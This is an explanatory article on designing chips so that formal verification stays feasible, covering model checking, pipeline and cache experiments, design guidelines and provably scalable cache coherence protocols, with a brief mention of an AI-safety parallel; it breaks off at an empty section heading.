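# Constraining hardware design so that verification stays feasible, and the parallel case for AI models

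## How chips are checked and why the design sets the difficulty

Design for verification means choosing a chip design partly because it will be easier to check. In the chip industry, verification means checking, before manufacture, that a design does what its specification says. Engineers do this by simulation and mathematical proof, and the work can be easy for one design and infeasible for another of similar size. Some designers therefore accept a slower, larger or less flexible chip to get a design that they can prove correct, test exhaustively or hold to a guaranteed time limit. Some AI safety researchers similarly argue that developers should restrict the architectures and training methods of AI models so that people can still check what the models do.

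A processor can give a wrong answer because its design is wrong or because that particular chip has failed. A design bug is present in every copy of the chip. *Verification-Aware Processor Design* (Lungu, 2009), a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, gives the example of the floating-point division bug in Intel's Pentium, which led to a costly recall. A random hardware fault is a physical failure in one chip, such as a stored bit flipped by radiation or a transistor that wears out. Checking the design before manufacture can remove a design bug but cannot stop a transistor from wearing out years later. Running the same program on two identical cores and comparing their outputs, which engineers call lockstep, catches a fault in either core. It does little to catch design bugs, because both cores contain the same mistake and will tend to give the same wrong answer.

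### Registers and states

Engineers describe most digital chips at the register-transfer level, as registers connected by logic. A register is a group of storage cells that holds a number. At each clock tick, the logic computes a new value for every register from the current register values and the inputs. The values in all the registers at one moment make up a state, and the state space is the set of all combinations of values the registers can hold. A design with n bits of storage has 2^n combinations, but the reachable states, which are those the design can enter after a reset, may be far fewer.

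*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Three numbers a, b and c arrive at each tick. Register r1 takes a + b, r2 takes c, r3 takes a + c and r4 takes b. One tick later, register d1 takes r1 + r2 and d2 takes r3 + r4. An engineer wants to show that d1 always equals d2. This is easy to see, since both hold a + b + c, but the six 16-bit registers hold 96 bits, so there are about 8 × 10^28 possible states.

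### Trying every case

An engineer can test a small enough block with every combination of input and stored state. A block with 16 input bits and 4 bits of state has 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, which take about one second to test at a million tests a second. Passing them all is as good as a proof, provided that the tester can put the block into each of its states and knows the right answer in every case.

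Each additional input bit doubles the number of tests needed to cover every case. Two 64-bit operands have 2^128 possible pairs of values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Equipment a thousand times faster could cover only about ten more bits in the same time.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so testing all 2^54 pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would request. Dijkstra argued that engineers who treat such a circuit as a black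 box can only sample its behaviour, so they have to look inside. Whether they can establish that it is correct therefore depends partly on its internal structure. He was writing mainly about programs, but he thought many of his points applied equally to hardware.

He also pointed out that a system becomes much less likely to be correct as it grows. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole system is correct with probability roughly p^N. A system of a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, is about 37% likely to be correct.

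### Simulation

Simulation runs a model of the design on random or hand-picked inputs for as many clock cycles as the team's resources allow. It works on very large designs and can reveal bugs, but it can never show that none remain, as Dijkstra pointed out about program testing. A bug that appears only after a rare sequence of events may not turn up in years of simulated operation.

Simulation also needs a source of correct answers. Teams that build processors for RISC-V, an open instruction set, commonly compare the processor's state with that of a reference model, cycle by cycle. *LACE* (2026), a paper on adding instructions to such processors, points out that this method assumes the reference model has no bugs.

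### Model checking

Model checking automatically proves that a property holds in every reachable state of a design. The engineer describes the design as a finite-state machine and writes down the properties it must satisfy. If a property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps from the initial state to the violation, which the engineer can use for debugging.

Early model checkers stored each state separately and could handle only designs of modest size. Symbolic model checkers store whole sets of states in compressed form. Lungu reports that they have handled 10^20 and later 10^120 reachable states on sufficiently regular designs. Many tools use induction instead of visiting the states. They show that the property holds at the start and that no state satisfying it can lead in one step to a state that violates it.

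The six-register example shows how induction can fail on a property that is true. The tool can pick a state in which d1 equals d2 but r1 + r2 differs from r3 + r4. One tick later d1 and d2 differ, so the induction fails. The design can never enter that state, but the property does not rule it out. Adding the helper statement r1 + r2 = r3 + r4, which holds in every reachable state, makes the proof succeed at once. A person sees this helper immediately, but IC3, a leading algorithm for finding helpers automatically, has to build it from simple clauses about individual bits. Su and colleagues show that the number of clauses needed for this example grows exponentially with the width of the registers.

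When a full proof is not feasible, an engineer can use bounded model checking, which searches for violations within a fixed number of steps. A clean result does not rule out violations after those steps. Tools have improved a great deal, but 46 cases in the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition went unsolved. Su and colleagues used a large language model to propose helper statements and a model checker to test them, which let them prove that two small RISC-V cores met a standard set of instruction checks. For multiplication and division, however, they checked the cores against substitute operations instead of the real arithmetic.

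A completed proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down, for the model that someone built. If the list omits a requirement, the tool will not catch a design that breaks it. Writing good properties takes a lot of labour and a deep understanding of the design, as *From Language to Logic* (2026) observes. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), from Siemens EDA, a large maker of chip-design software, warns that a finished product can fail even when every block is correct and every formal property passes, because separately checked parts interact in ways that nobody specified.

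### Theorem proving

In theorem proving, a person builds a logical deduction from axioms to the claim that the design is correct, usually with software that automates part of the work. The method can verify more than model checking can, and researchers have used it on processors that reorder instructions, predict the outcome of branches and recover from exceptions. But it takes intense specialist labour. Lungu also complains that it is unclear how much of the proof must change when the design does, and that a stalled proof gives little hint of what to try next, whereas a model checker at least returns a counterexample.

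Some tools combine theorem proving and model checking. Cadence SMV, which Lungu used for her work on processor cores, has a theorem-proving layer that breaks a large claim into smaller ones and a model checker that determines whether each one holds. Whether these are small enough for the model checker to handle depends heavily on the design.

### Why size is a poor guide

A property usually depends on only part of a design. Engineers call that part the property's cone of influence, and a proof can ignore everything outside it. A chip may hold millions of bits, but if only forty can affect the property, the proof has to cover just those forty. Connecting one unit to another to make the chip faster can add the second unit's registers to the cone.

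Symmetry can save even more. Lungu describes eight processors that share memory, one of which has exclusive access to a block of data while the other seven have none. There are eight such states, one for each possible owner, but if the processors are interchangeable, the tool needs to check only one. N interchangeable parts can cut the number of states by a factor of up to N factorial, which is 40,320 for eight processors. If the designer gives one of the eight a special role, the largest possible reduction falls to a factor of 5,040. Data can be symmetric too. If a design moves a value around without computing with it, one value can stand for all 2^B values of a B-bit word.

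Decomposition, or verifying each block separately, works when a design divides into largely independent blocks. Testing two 20-bit blocks together means covering 2^40 combinations, which takes nearly thirteen days at a million tests a second. Testing them separately takes about two seconds, plus the time needed to show that neither disturbs the other. Lungu cites Abdel-Hamid and colleagues, who set out to verify a circuit for the exponential function. The original design was not divided into modules, which made theorem proving intractable, so they restructured it into self-contained modules with fewer signals between them.

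An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) represents a logical function as a graph that tests the input bits in a fixed order and merges identical branches. Many symbolic model checkers also use OBDDs to store sets of states compactly. In *PolyAdd*, Drechsler (2020) gives an upper bound of 3i + 7 nodes for bit i of a sum, counting from zero. The top bit of a 64-bit addition therefore needs at most 196 nodes, although it depends on inputs with more than 10^38 possible combinations. Drechsler also proved that the work of constructing the diagrams stays within a polynomial bound for three adder designs, two of them built for speed, so a fast circuit can still be feasible to check.

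Multipliers take the same inputs, but these diagrams suit them badly. Earlier researchers found an efficient complete method, but it used a different kind of diagram and applied to only one type of multiplier. *Polynomial Circuit Verification using BDDs* (2021) gives similar guarantees for circuits with particular structures, such as tree-shaped ones. Outside such families, Drechsler notes, proof tools often handle circuits of several million gates but sometimes run out of time or memory, and engineers can hardly predict when.

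### Measuring the effort

Comparing designs requires measures other than size. Lungu chose several because no single one captures both the computer's work and the engineer's.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | Stored quantities that the tool must consider for a property | A design with more variables can still need less memory |
| OBDD nodes | Memory that a symbolic model checker allocates | The order in which the tool tests the bits can change the count from linear to exponential |
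| Properties and case splits | Statements to prove, and the separate cases into which the engineer divides each one | Only a rough proxy for human labour |
| Reachable states | States that the design can enter after a reset | A very large but regular set may be easy to check |

The first three describe the effort of a formal proof. Lungu used the number of reachable states when simulation would follow the proof, because it is relevant to both. In her experience with case splits, two properties with ten cases each took far more work than ten properties with two cases each, although both total twenty cases.

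### Verifiability as a design goal

In *Verification-Aware Microprocessor Design*, Lungu and Sorin (2007) proposed that architects treat ease of formal verification as a design constraint from the start, alongside speed, power and area. They objected that architects settled the main features early with little thought for verification, which a separate team carried out late in the process. A feature that gained a little speed could therefore add a great deal of verification work, and the company would find out only when major changes had become very difficult. Lungu compared this with power consumption, which architects began to consider early in design only once it became a critical limit.

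Lungu put verification at 60% to 70% of the resources that went into a new processor at that time, and the burden remains heavy. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 participants, found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), the company's announcement of the results, adds that only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects reported success with the first manufactured version, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that a 2024 change in how participants were recruited makes comparison with older editions unreliable. These figures show that verification takes much of a project's time and resources and often fails, but they don't show that poor design choices are the reason,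 and Siemens EDA declines to attribute the results to a single cause.

Other ways to address the problem include better tools and patches for bugs in chips already sold. Lungu objects that before a patch can work, someone must identify the bug and the chip must be able to detect it while running, and that the patch can slow the chip considerably.

Changing designs to make verification easier was also an older idea. Milne had earlier proposed inserting storage elements into logic circuits so that they had fewer possible states, and Lungu credits that proposal with the phrase "design for verifiability". Curzon and Leslie had trouble proving a network switch correct and suggested changes, including tighter synchronisation of arriving data, which the original designer accepted after checking the likely effect on performance. Lungu and Sorin applied the idea to whole processor features, such as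 caches and pipelines, and measured how much proof effort each choice added.

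## Finding which processor features make proof hard

An architect can find out which features make proof hard by building a small model of a processor, proving it correct, then changing one feature and proving it again. Lungu used Cadence SMV to do this for five features. She guessed the result before each experiment, and three of the five guesses were wrong.

### The test processor

Lungu's processor had a five-stage pipeline that fetched an instruction, decoded it, executed it, accessed memory and wrote back the result. Up to five instructions could be in progress at once, one in each stage. It was an in-order core, meaning it started instructions in program order, and it ran only arithmetic, branch, load and store instructions. It had one cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, and a translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent translations of programs' virtual addresses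 into physical memory addresses.

Her specification was a second, much simpler processor, which she called the abstract processor. It finishes every instruction in one cycle and has no cache, TLB or branch prediction, so its design has few places for mistakes. She set out to prove that the two processors always agree on thirteen quantities, including the address of the next instruction, the operands of each arithmetic operation and the value a load returns from memory.

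The two processors reach these values at different times, because the abstract one finishes an instruction while the other has only fetched it. Lungu synchronized them at the first stage and stored the abstract processor's results for later. Checking an instruction in the fourth stage requires the results the abstract processor computed three cycles earlier, so the proof has to cover these stored results as well as the processor's own registers.

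She left the arithmetic out of the proof. The tool treated the arithmetic unit as an unspecified function that always gives the same output for the same inputs. The proof could therefore show that the right operands reached the unit and that the right register received the result, but not that the unit added correctly.

### Pipeline depth

Lungu expected a deeper pipeline to be harder to verify because it has more instructions in progress at once. She compared the five-stage design with a four-stage one, which fetched and decoded in a single stage, and a six-stage one, which had a second stage for memory access. In her printed table, the OBDD node counts for four and five stages are one row too low. The table below corrects this, which makes the five-stage counts match those she gives for the same processor in her cache experiment.

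| Property | State variables at 4, 5 and 6 stages | OBDD nodes at 4, 5 and 6 stages |
|---|---|---|
| Value returned by a load | 30, 41, 52 | 35,157; 102,658; 496,682 |
| Operands of an arithmetic operation | 22, 29, 37 | 13,224; 26,917; 265,099 |
| Result of an arithmetic operation | 9, 36, 36 | 7,326; 10,731; 11,176 |
| Instruction fetched | 0, 9, 9 | 123; 1,080; 10,019 |

For the load value, going from four stages to six multiplied the number of state variables by 1.7 and the number of nodes by 14. The extra stages added work only for the computer. The number of cases the engineer had to set up did not change for any property, because an extra stage does not create a new path through the processor.

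The position of the new stage also mattered. Splitting fetch from decode increased the number of state variables for twelve of the thirteen properties, while adding a second memory stage increased it for only four. Two processors with the same number of stages can therefore need different amounts of proof effort.

The exact ratios deserve some caution because an unlucky ordering of the bits may explain some of the jumps. Between five and six stages, for example, the node count for the fetched instruction rose ninefold although the number of state variables stayed at nine. The way Lungu set up the proof, with stored results for every later stage, also accounts for part of the node counts.

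She concluded that a chip with several short-pipeline cores should be easier to verify than one with a very deep pipeline, such as the Pentium 4. But her experiment covered only single cores. If cores share memory, verifying the chip also requires a proof of the cache coherence protocol, the rules that keep the cores' private copies of the same data consistent.

### Cache organisation

A fully associative cache can put a block of data in any of its slots. A set-associative cache uses some bits of the address, called the index, to choose a small set of slots, and can put the block in any slot of that set. A direct-mapped cache has one slot for each index. With higher associativity, the processor finds its data in the cache more often, but the cache is slower and uses more power.

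Lungu guessed that fully associative caches would be the easiest to verify because all their slots are interchangeable, and they were. The load-value proof needed 75,763 nodes with a fully associative cache and TLB, 102,658 with set-associative ones and 136,894 with direct-mapped ones. For the physical address, the count was 3,477 with the fully associative design and more than 11,000 with each of the other two.

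The difficulty of the proof depends on how the design uses an address. Cadence SMV can exploit symmetry in a value only if the design does nothing with it except compare it with other values of the same type. A fully associative cache splits each address into two such values, one to identify the block and one to give the position inside it. A cache divided into sets also needs an index, which adds a third value. The number of slots did not affect the difficulty, because the tool could leave the number of sets unspecified and prove the property for every size at once.

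Large fully associative caches are impractical to build, so this result is mostly useful for small buffers. For processors with two levels of cache, Lungu suggested dividing addresses more similarly in both, a change that designers could apply more widely. If the two caches divide addresses differently, the tool may need five symmetric values to represent one address. Using the same block size in both reduces this to four, and matching their indexes reduces it to three. To match the indexes, a second-level cache that is K times larger must also be K times more associative. This can be impractical. With an 8-kilobyte, four-way first-level cache, a 2-megabyte second-level cache would need about a thousand ways.

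### The guesses that failed

When a set is full, the cache needs a policy for choosing which block to replace. Replacing the least recently used block turned out to be only marginally harder to prove than random replacement, although Lungu had expected it to be the hardest because it gives otherwise identical slots different histories. The policy adds a counter to every slot, but each property depends on only a few slots, so most of the counters lie outside that property's cone of influence.

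She also expected specialised arithmetic units to be harder to verify than identical ones, since they break the symmetry between units. But when she moved from one type of unit to three, the arithmetic result still needed 30 state variables and 10,462 nodes. Each instruction uses only one of the units, so the theorem-proving layer can handle each type of instruction separately. Her model left out the arithmetic itself, so this result covers the routing of operands and results and doesn't show that a specialised multiplier is as easy to verify as an adder.

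Operand bypassing sends a result straight from one pipeline stage to a later instruction that needs it, before the result reaches the register file. Architects had long regarded it as a major source of complexity. Lungu compared a processor that used bypassing with one that made the later instruction wait, and to her surprise found no significant difference in proof effort. Both processors have to detect that one instruction depends on another, and deciding when to wait requires the same information as forwarding the value.

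Removing bypassing would have slowed the processor without making the proof easier. It might still help with another tool or processor, but an architect would have to measure that too. Lungu's figures come from one tool and one very small processor in 2009. She expected pipeline depth to matter even more in realistic processors but did not test any, and her model had none of the hardware that out-of-order cores use to reorder instructions for speed. Many current tools use SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true, so her node counts would not apply directly to them.

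### Power management

A processor can compute every answer correctly and still use too much power. Lungu modelled a controller that keeps a multicore chip within a power budget by adjusting the voltage and frequency of its cores. She used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and measured verification effort by the number of reachable states and transitions between them. She took the probabilities that a core would become more or less busy from simulations of six benchmark programs.

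Performance stopped improving at about five voltage levels, whereas earlier researchers had proposed ten. Offering several frequencies at each voltage greatly increased the number of states, slightly reduced the time spent over budget, and lowered performance somewhat. Two frequencies per voltage gave most of the benefit.

The number of cores under one controller mattered most. Going from two cores to three gained almost no performance but enormously increased the number of states, and the model checker could not handle one controller for all six cores. Lungu recommended controllers for pairs of cores, with four or five voltage levels. Groups of three would have looked about as good on performance and power alone. Her model was rough, with only four levels of activity per core and performance proportional to frequency, so a team would still need detailed simulation before building such a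 controller.

Lungu also redesigned power gating, another power-saving feature, to guarantee a limit on its worst case. Power gating cuts the supply to an idle part of the processor, such as a floating-point unit, so that it stops leaking energy. Switching the unit off and on again uses as much energy as the unit leaks in eight cycles, and in Lungu's model it must stay off for 19 cycles to break even. The controller therefore has to predict how long the unit will stay idle. An existing scheme saved up to 88% of a unit's leakage energy on some benchmarks but used 17% more on others, and over shorter periods the loss reached 70%.

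Simulation cannot rule out such losses for every program, and an attacker could write a program to cause them. A controller that has to guess also cannot guarantee that power gating never loses energy. Lungu therefore set a limit she could enforce, allowing power gating to waste at most 2% of a unit's leakage energy over each block of 5,000 cycles.

A small circuit, the token-counting guard, enforces this limit. One token stands for the energy the unit leaks in one cycle, and each block starts with 100 tokens, which is 2% of 5,000. Every 50 cycles, the guard adds tokens for energy saved or removes them for energy lost. If the remaining tokens would not cover the worst possible loss in the next 50 cycles, the guard disables power gating until the next block. The limit therefore holds for any program, including those nobody has simulated.

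In simulation, the guard also saved 3.5% more energy on average than the original scheme and roughly halved its slowdown. The guard and its monitoring circuit added at most 0.06% to the core's area and power. Power gating itself added little to the functional proof, because the rest of the processor can treat a switched-off unit much like a busy one, which it already handles. Engineers must still prove that the scheduler sends a wake-up signal when it needs the unit, and that the unit then wakes within a fixed number of cycles. They can prove each of these without modelling the whole processor.

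### Working rules for designers

In *Design Guidelines for Formal Verification*, Sullerey gives eight rules for designers who have never done a formal proof. He worked as both a designer and a verification engineer at Juniper Networks, which makes networking equipment. He drew on several projects, mainly an Ethernet switch on which designers and verification engineers cooperated from early on. He gives no measurements of proof effort, so his rules rest on experience.

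He considers it most important to divide a design into small blocks that each do one job. His example is a circuit that reads the headers of incoming network packets. It has to discard packets that lack a proper start or end marker and packets shorter than the 40-byte minimum. A designer might write one state machine that handles bad markers, short packets and header formats together. Every property then depends on all three, since a packet can be both short and badly marked.

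Sullerey splits the work into three stages. The first repairs or discards packets with bad markers, the next drops short packets, and the last reads the headers. Once an engineer has proved that only properly marked packets leave the first stage, they can assume this when verifying the next stage. They can then verify the header reader without considering any malformed packets.

Clear interfaces also make proof easier, because a proof of one block must state what its neighbours may send. Sullerey describes a memory block with eight clients, one of which needs faster service. An explicit priority signal makes the assumption simple to write. The designer could instead have the block infer priority from the command type and data length, since only that client sends long requests of that type. Anyone verifying the block would then have to reconstruct this hidden rule, and a later change could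 break it.

Designers should also keep the state space in mind, and gate counts can mislead them here. Sullerey compares three versions of a seven-stage pipeline that many threads share, a thread being a separate stream of instructions:

- A restricted pipeline, in which a thread never has more than one instruction at a time.
- Several copies of the restricted pipeline side by side.
- An unrestricted pipeline, in which a thread can have several instructions at once.

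The restricted and unrestricted pipelines have similar numbers of gates, but the unrestricted one is much harder to prove. It is even harder to prove than the side-by-side copies, which have many more gates. An instruction in the unrestricted pipeline may need a result that an earlier instruction has not yet written back, so the stages need connections between them. The drawback of the restriction is that a thread can start at most one instruction every seven cycles, so the chip needs many threads to stay busy.

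This is consistent with Lungu's result for bypassing. Both of her processors allowed dependent instructions into the pipeline together, so they needed logic to detect the dependence. Sullerey's restricted pipeline keeps dependent instructions apart, so it does not need that logic.

His rule on symmetry is to handle the exceptions separately. In one example, packets arrive on buses that are 512, 256 and 128 bits wide, and a central block distributes them to two processing engines. If the designer converts all three to 256 bits first, the central block can treat them alike. If that block also passes the data through unchanged, the proof can replace the 256-bit bus with a single bit.

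Designers should write down the facts their code relies on, for example that a certain queue can never fill up. These facts are often easier to prove than the final property, and the tool can then use them to help prove it. Designers should also keep memories and complicated calculations in separate modules. An engineer can then replace the cipher in a cryptography pipeline with something simpler, without editing the production code, to prove that the pipeline fetches the right key and stores its results correctly.

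The remaining rules concern designs too large to prove in full. If a design tracks thousands of independent items, such as cache lines or packet queues, the designer has to ensure that an error in one item can never affect another. An engineer needs this isolation to let the tool pick any one item, prove the design correct for that item and leave the others free to do anything, even illegal things. The last rule is to make the size of a design adjustable.

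### Shrinking a design for proof

Sullerey's example of an adjustable design is a scheduler that chooses among 4,096 clients. It is a tree of identical arbiters, with 256 in the first layer, 16 in the second and one in the third. Each arbiter chooses among 16 requests. Each client has an 8-bit credit count that drops by one whenever the scheduler picks that client. The properties to be proved depend on a very large part of this design. With four requests per arbiter and 3-bit counts, the scheduler has only 64 clients but keeps all three layers and the interactions between them. An engineer can prove the properties on this small version first, then increase the sizes until the tool reaches its limit.

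Sullerey considers a proof of the small version very close to a proof of the original. That depends on the design behaving the same way at every size. For example, a queue needs special handling when full or empty, and a small queue can still reach both states. But a mistake that appears only when an 8-bit count passes 200 cannot appear in a 3-bit version. A single proof covering every size needs stronger restrictions on the design, such as the comparison-only rule Lungu relied on for her caches.

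Engineers at Arm used more drastic reductions on the Cortex-A77, a high-performance core for mobile devices. In *Formal verification of Macro-op cache for Arm Cortex-A77, and its successor CPU*, Agrawal describes the work on the core's instruction fetch unit, to which Arm had added a cache for decoded instructions. He knew the unit was too complex for full proofs and aimed to find bugs early.

He cut tables such as the TLB to about two entries, because bugs usually arise when the hardware adds, removes or replaces an entry and hardly ever depend on which entry it is. The fetch unit passes decoded instructions along unchanged, so he cut the data part of each instruction to two bits. He also started the search with the caches already filled with legal contents, so the tool didn't have to run through the many cycles needed to fill them. He estimates that without that step the team would have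 found fewer than 20% of the bugs it did.

Formal verification found about two fifths of the bugs Arm discovered while testing the fetch unit separately, and about a sixth of all the bugs found in that unit. In two weeks on the next core, it found seven bugs in a new rule that kept the two instruction caches consistent. Agrawal thinks his colleagues would eventually have found most of the bugs by other methods, but perhaps not before the first delivery to customers.

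The chip that Arm sold kept its full-size tables, so these reductions didn't slow it down, but they took engineering time and reduced coverage. In one mode, Agrawal made every TLB lookup succeed, which cut the time to reach some situations to less than a quarter. This hid any bug that needed a failed lookup, so he also ran the tool with failures allowed. The design affects how much work the reductions take. If a table has no adjustable size, an engineer has to override individual signals to shrink it. Sullerey recommends putting memories in their own modules, which makes them easier to replace.

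In *Applying Formal Verification Techniques to Verify a Fetch Unit*, Jiménez González measured what such reductions save on a fetch unit at the processor company Semidynamics, using 263 checks and a seven-day limit. The reduced version halved the number of sets and ways in the memories and shortened the address tags, which cut the stored bits in the TLB and cache tags from 11,520 to 1,728. Later versions kept these reductions in the parts they did not replace.

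| Version of the fetch unit | Running time | Unfinished proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | Stopped after 7 days | 4 |
| Shrunken | Stopped after 7 days | 3 |
| Cache replaced by a simple model | 28.7 hours | 0 |
| Cache and TLB replaced by simple models | 20.5 hours | 0 |
| TLB replaced by a list of assumptions | 19.8 hours | 0 |

Removing 85% of those bits allowed only one more proof to finish. In every version, at least three quarters of the proofs took less than 100 seconds, so a few hard proofs accounted for most of the time. Replacing the memories altogether made the hard proofs feasible.

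A finished proof here means that the tool found no violation within 75 cycles. The simple cache model also responds within a cycle or so, whereas a real memory can take hundreds, so the tool could miss a bug that appears only during a long wait. The assumptions are safe only if the real TLB satisfies all of them. Jiménez González warns that writing them can take as much work as verifying the TLB. He recommends using such assumptions for modules that a team has already verified, because the team can reuse the properties it has proved.

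## Designing cache coherence protocols that can be proved for any number of cores

Engineers can usually model-check a cache coherence protocol for two or three cores. A chip may have dozens, and a proof for three cores does not automatically hold for thirty. Some researchers have therefore designed protocols without the features that prevent a proof for a few cores from extending to many. Others have removed features so that checking a few cores needs less computation.

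### Two cores and one memory location

Wyse (2025), in *The Open-Source BlackParrot-BedRock Cache Coherence System*, uses an example with two cores, A and B, to explain the coherence problem. Both cores load a memory location M containing 0, so each has a copy in its private cache. B then stores 1, which changes only B's copy. If A loads M again, it gets 0, although a programmer would expect 1.

A coherence protocol prevents this by ensuring that, at any moment, either one core can read and write a location, or any number of cores can read it and none can write to it. Many protocols enforce this rule with a directory, which records the caches that hold each block of data. Before B can write to M, its cache sends a request to the directory. The directory sends A's cache a message to invalidate its copy, waits for an acknowledgement and then gives B permission to write. The next time A loads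 M, its cache has no valid copy, so the directory arranges for it to receive the new value from B.

Most multicore processors use a variant of the MESI protocol, named after the four states a cached block can be in. A modified block is the only cached copy and has changed since it came from memory. An exclusive block is the only cached copy and has not changed. A shared block may also be in other caches, so no core can write to it. An invalid block cannot be used.

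The protocol gets complicated because messages take time to arrive. Suppose A and B both hold M in the shared state and both want to write. In some protocols, each cache sends an upgrade request, which is a request for permission to write without the data, since the cache already has it. If A's request reaches the directory first, the directory invalidates B's copy while B's request is still on its way. B's request is now outdated because B no longer has the data. The designer has to specify what B's cache does when it receives an invalidation instead of permission, and what the directory does with B's request.

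A cache waiting for a reply is in a transient state, between its old state and its new one. Each cache can be in any of its stable or transient states while the others are in theirs and several messages are in transit, so the number of combinations rises steeply with the number of caches. In *High-Speed Formal Verification of Heterogeneous Coherence Hierarchies*, Beu, Poovey and colleagues counted the reachable states of two protocols with Murphi, a model checker that generates every reachable state in turn. One was a MESI protocol with a directory, and the other sent requests to every cache over a shared bus.

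| Caches | States, directory protocol | Time | States, broadcast protocol | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 599 | 0.1 seconds | 3,117 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 7,077 | 0.1 seconds | 166,562 | 4.8 seconds |
| 4 | 108,203 | 3.3 seconds | 4,307,049 | 5.5 minutes |
| 5 | 1,345,019 | 92 seconds | 132,871,278 | 3.5 days |
| 6 | 26,361,918 | 4.4 hours | Over 500 million | Over 46 days |

Each extra cache multiplied the directory protocol's states by roughly 12 to 20. Even at the lowest rate, a system with 16 caches would have more than 10^18 states. Exploiting the symmetry between caches cannot offset this growth. Beu and colleagues put the reduction in states at up to 90%, or a factor of ten, which a single extra cache more than cancels.

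Designers can also appeal to symmetry informally. *Modeling a Cache Coherence Protocol with the Guarded Action Language* (2018) describes a protocol for a 1,024-core chip. The team did not expect to check the full design and argued that symmetry made this unnecessary. They decided to model at least three processors, because some types of transaction could not occur with fewer. This is a reasonable way to look for bugs, but Beu and colleagues point out that nobody has proved in general that checking a scaled-down system is enough to verify a large one, so a designer who wants that guarantee has to build it into the protocol.

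### Making a large system behave like a small one

Zhang, Lebeck and Sorin (2010), in *Fractal Coherence*, proposed protocols in which a large system behaves like its smallest part. Their protocol TreeFractal arranges the cores as the leaves of a binary tree. Each internal node keeps copies of the address tags and coherence states of the caches below it, and connects those caches to the rest of the system.

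The proof starts with the smallest complete system, which has two cores under one top node. *Fractal Coherence*, Lintzmayer's short summary of the paper, reports that the model checker Murphi explored this system's 12,031,400 states in three hours. A different tool then confirmed that a single core and a pair of cores under an internal node behave identically towards everything outside them. A designer can therefore replace any core in the verified system with a pair, and the new system must also be coherent. Repeating this step produces a tree of any size, so two automatic checks are enough for any number of cores.

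This works only if the rest of the chip cannot tell whether it is dealing with one core or a whole group. Voskuilen and Vijaykumar (2014), in *Fractal++*, identify two common optimisations that earlier fractal protocols had to give up for this reason:

- **Direct replies.** In a conventional directory protocol, a cache that holds the data can send it straight to the cache that needs it. In a fractal protocol, groups cannot communicate directly, so the reply has to travel through the levels above them.
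- **Parallel invalidations.** A conventional directory can tell every cache with a copy to invalidate it at the same time. The earlier fractal protocols had to invalidate some copies one after another, in a fixed order.

TreeFractal had other drawbacks. *High-performance fractal coherence* (2014) points out that each miss traveled up and down many levels of the tree, and that every level stored another copy of the tags below it. A core reading an unmodified block also had to get it from the nearest cache with a copy, even when a larger shared cache could have supplied it faster.

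Researchers disagree about how much this slowed the chip. Zhang, Lebeck and Sorin reported performance comparable to conventional protocols, and Lintzmayer adds that TreeFractal performed best on nearly all the benchmarks with two or four cores, although a tree that small has only one or two levels. *High-performance fractal coherence* tested 16 cores and introduced FlatFractal, a protocol that keeps the tree as a logical structure but stores the information in an ordinary directory and lets reads use the shared cache. FlatFractal performed 57% better than TreeFractal on average and came within 3% of a conventional directory protocol, so TreeFractal must have been far behind the conventional one in that test.

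Voskuilen and Vijaykumar then simulated the protocols on 32 cores. On a single-socket system, where all the cores share one processor package, the best earlier fractal protocol was on average 8% and at most 26% slower than a conventional directory protocol. With four sockets, where messages take longer, it was on average 12% and at most 34% slower. Their protocol, Fractal++, gets most of the benefit of direct replies and invalidates copies fully in parallel, while keeping groups indistinguishable from single cores. It performed nearly as well as the directory protocol.

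Most of the slowdown therefore came from the particular protocols, not from the requirement that makes the proof possible. Finding this out took several years and two redesigns, and all of these results come from simulations.

### Proving a flat protocol for any number of cores

Fractal Coherence suits a system that grows by adding levels. It does not help when designers add more cores to the same level, as Meng Zhang acknowledges in *Scalably Verifiable Cache Coherence* (2013). For these flat protocols, *PVCoherence* (Zhang, Bingham and colleagues, 2014) uses parametric verification, which proves a property without specifying the number of cores.

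One common form of parametric verification relies on the fact that any violation of the single-writer rule involves two cores, one that can write and another that can read or write at the same time. An engineer can model those two cores exactly and replace all the others with one abstract core, which can send any message the others could send. The model stays the same size however many cores the chip has. If the two exactly modeled cores can never break the rule, and the protocol treats all cores alike, then no two cores in a real system can break it either.

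The abstract core can also do things that no real core would do, such as returning modified data for a block that one of the exact cores already has permission to write. The model checker then reports a violation that could not happen on the chip, so the engineer has to add a helper statement that rules out the impossible message and prove that statement too. This approach resembles Sullerey's advice to prove a design for one item while leaving the others free to do anything.

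This method works poorly for some protocols. The abstract core cannot represent a core with a special role, because the proof depends on the cores being interchangeable. Protocols in which the directory waits for an exact number of replies are also difficult, because the right number depends on how many caches hold the block, and the abstract core hides that kind of detail. Even without this method, the team that modelled the 1,024-core protocol found counting replies to be one of its main challenges, since a wrong count eventually makes the system deadlock.

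PVCoherence gives architects guidelines for designing protocols that parametric verification can handle. Zhang, Bingham and colleagues compared the performance, storage and scalability of a protocol that follows these guidelines with those of a highly optimised one that parametric verification cannot prove. Meng Zhang's dissertation covers both PVCoherence and Fractal Coherence, and concludes that correctness was guaranteed without sacrificing performance or other benefits. The later 16-core results contradict that conclusion for TreeFractal, so relying on it for PVCoherence would be unwise without independent measurements.

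Parametric checkers also have trouble with hierarchies, because a core, a group of cores and the top of the tree have different roles. *Verifiable Hierarchical Protocols with Network Invariants on Parametric Systems* (Matthews, Bingham and Sorin, 2016) takes the same approach as PVCoherence, defining a class of hierarchical protocols, Neo, whose required properties make automatic safety proofs possible.

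### Separating the levels of a hierarchy

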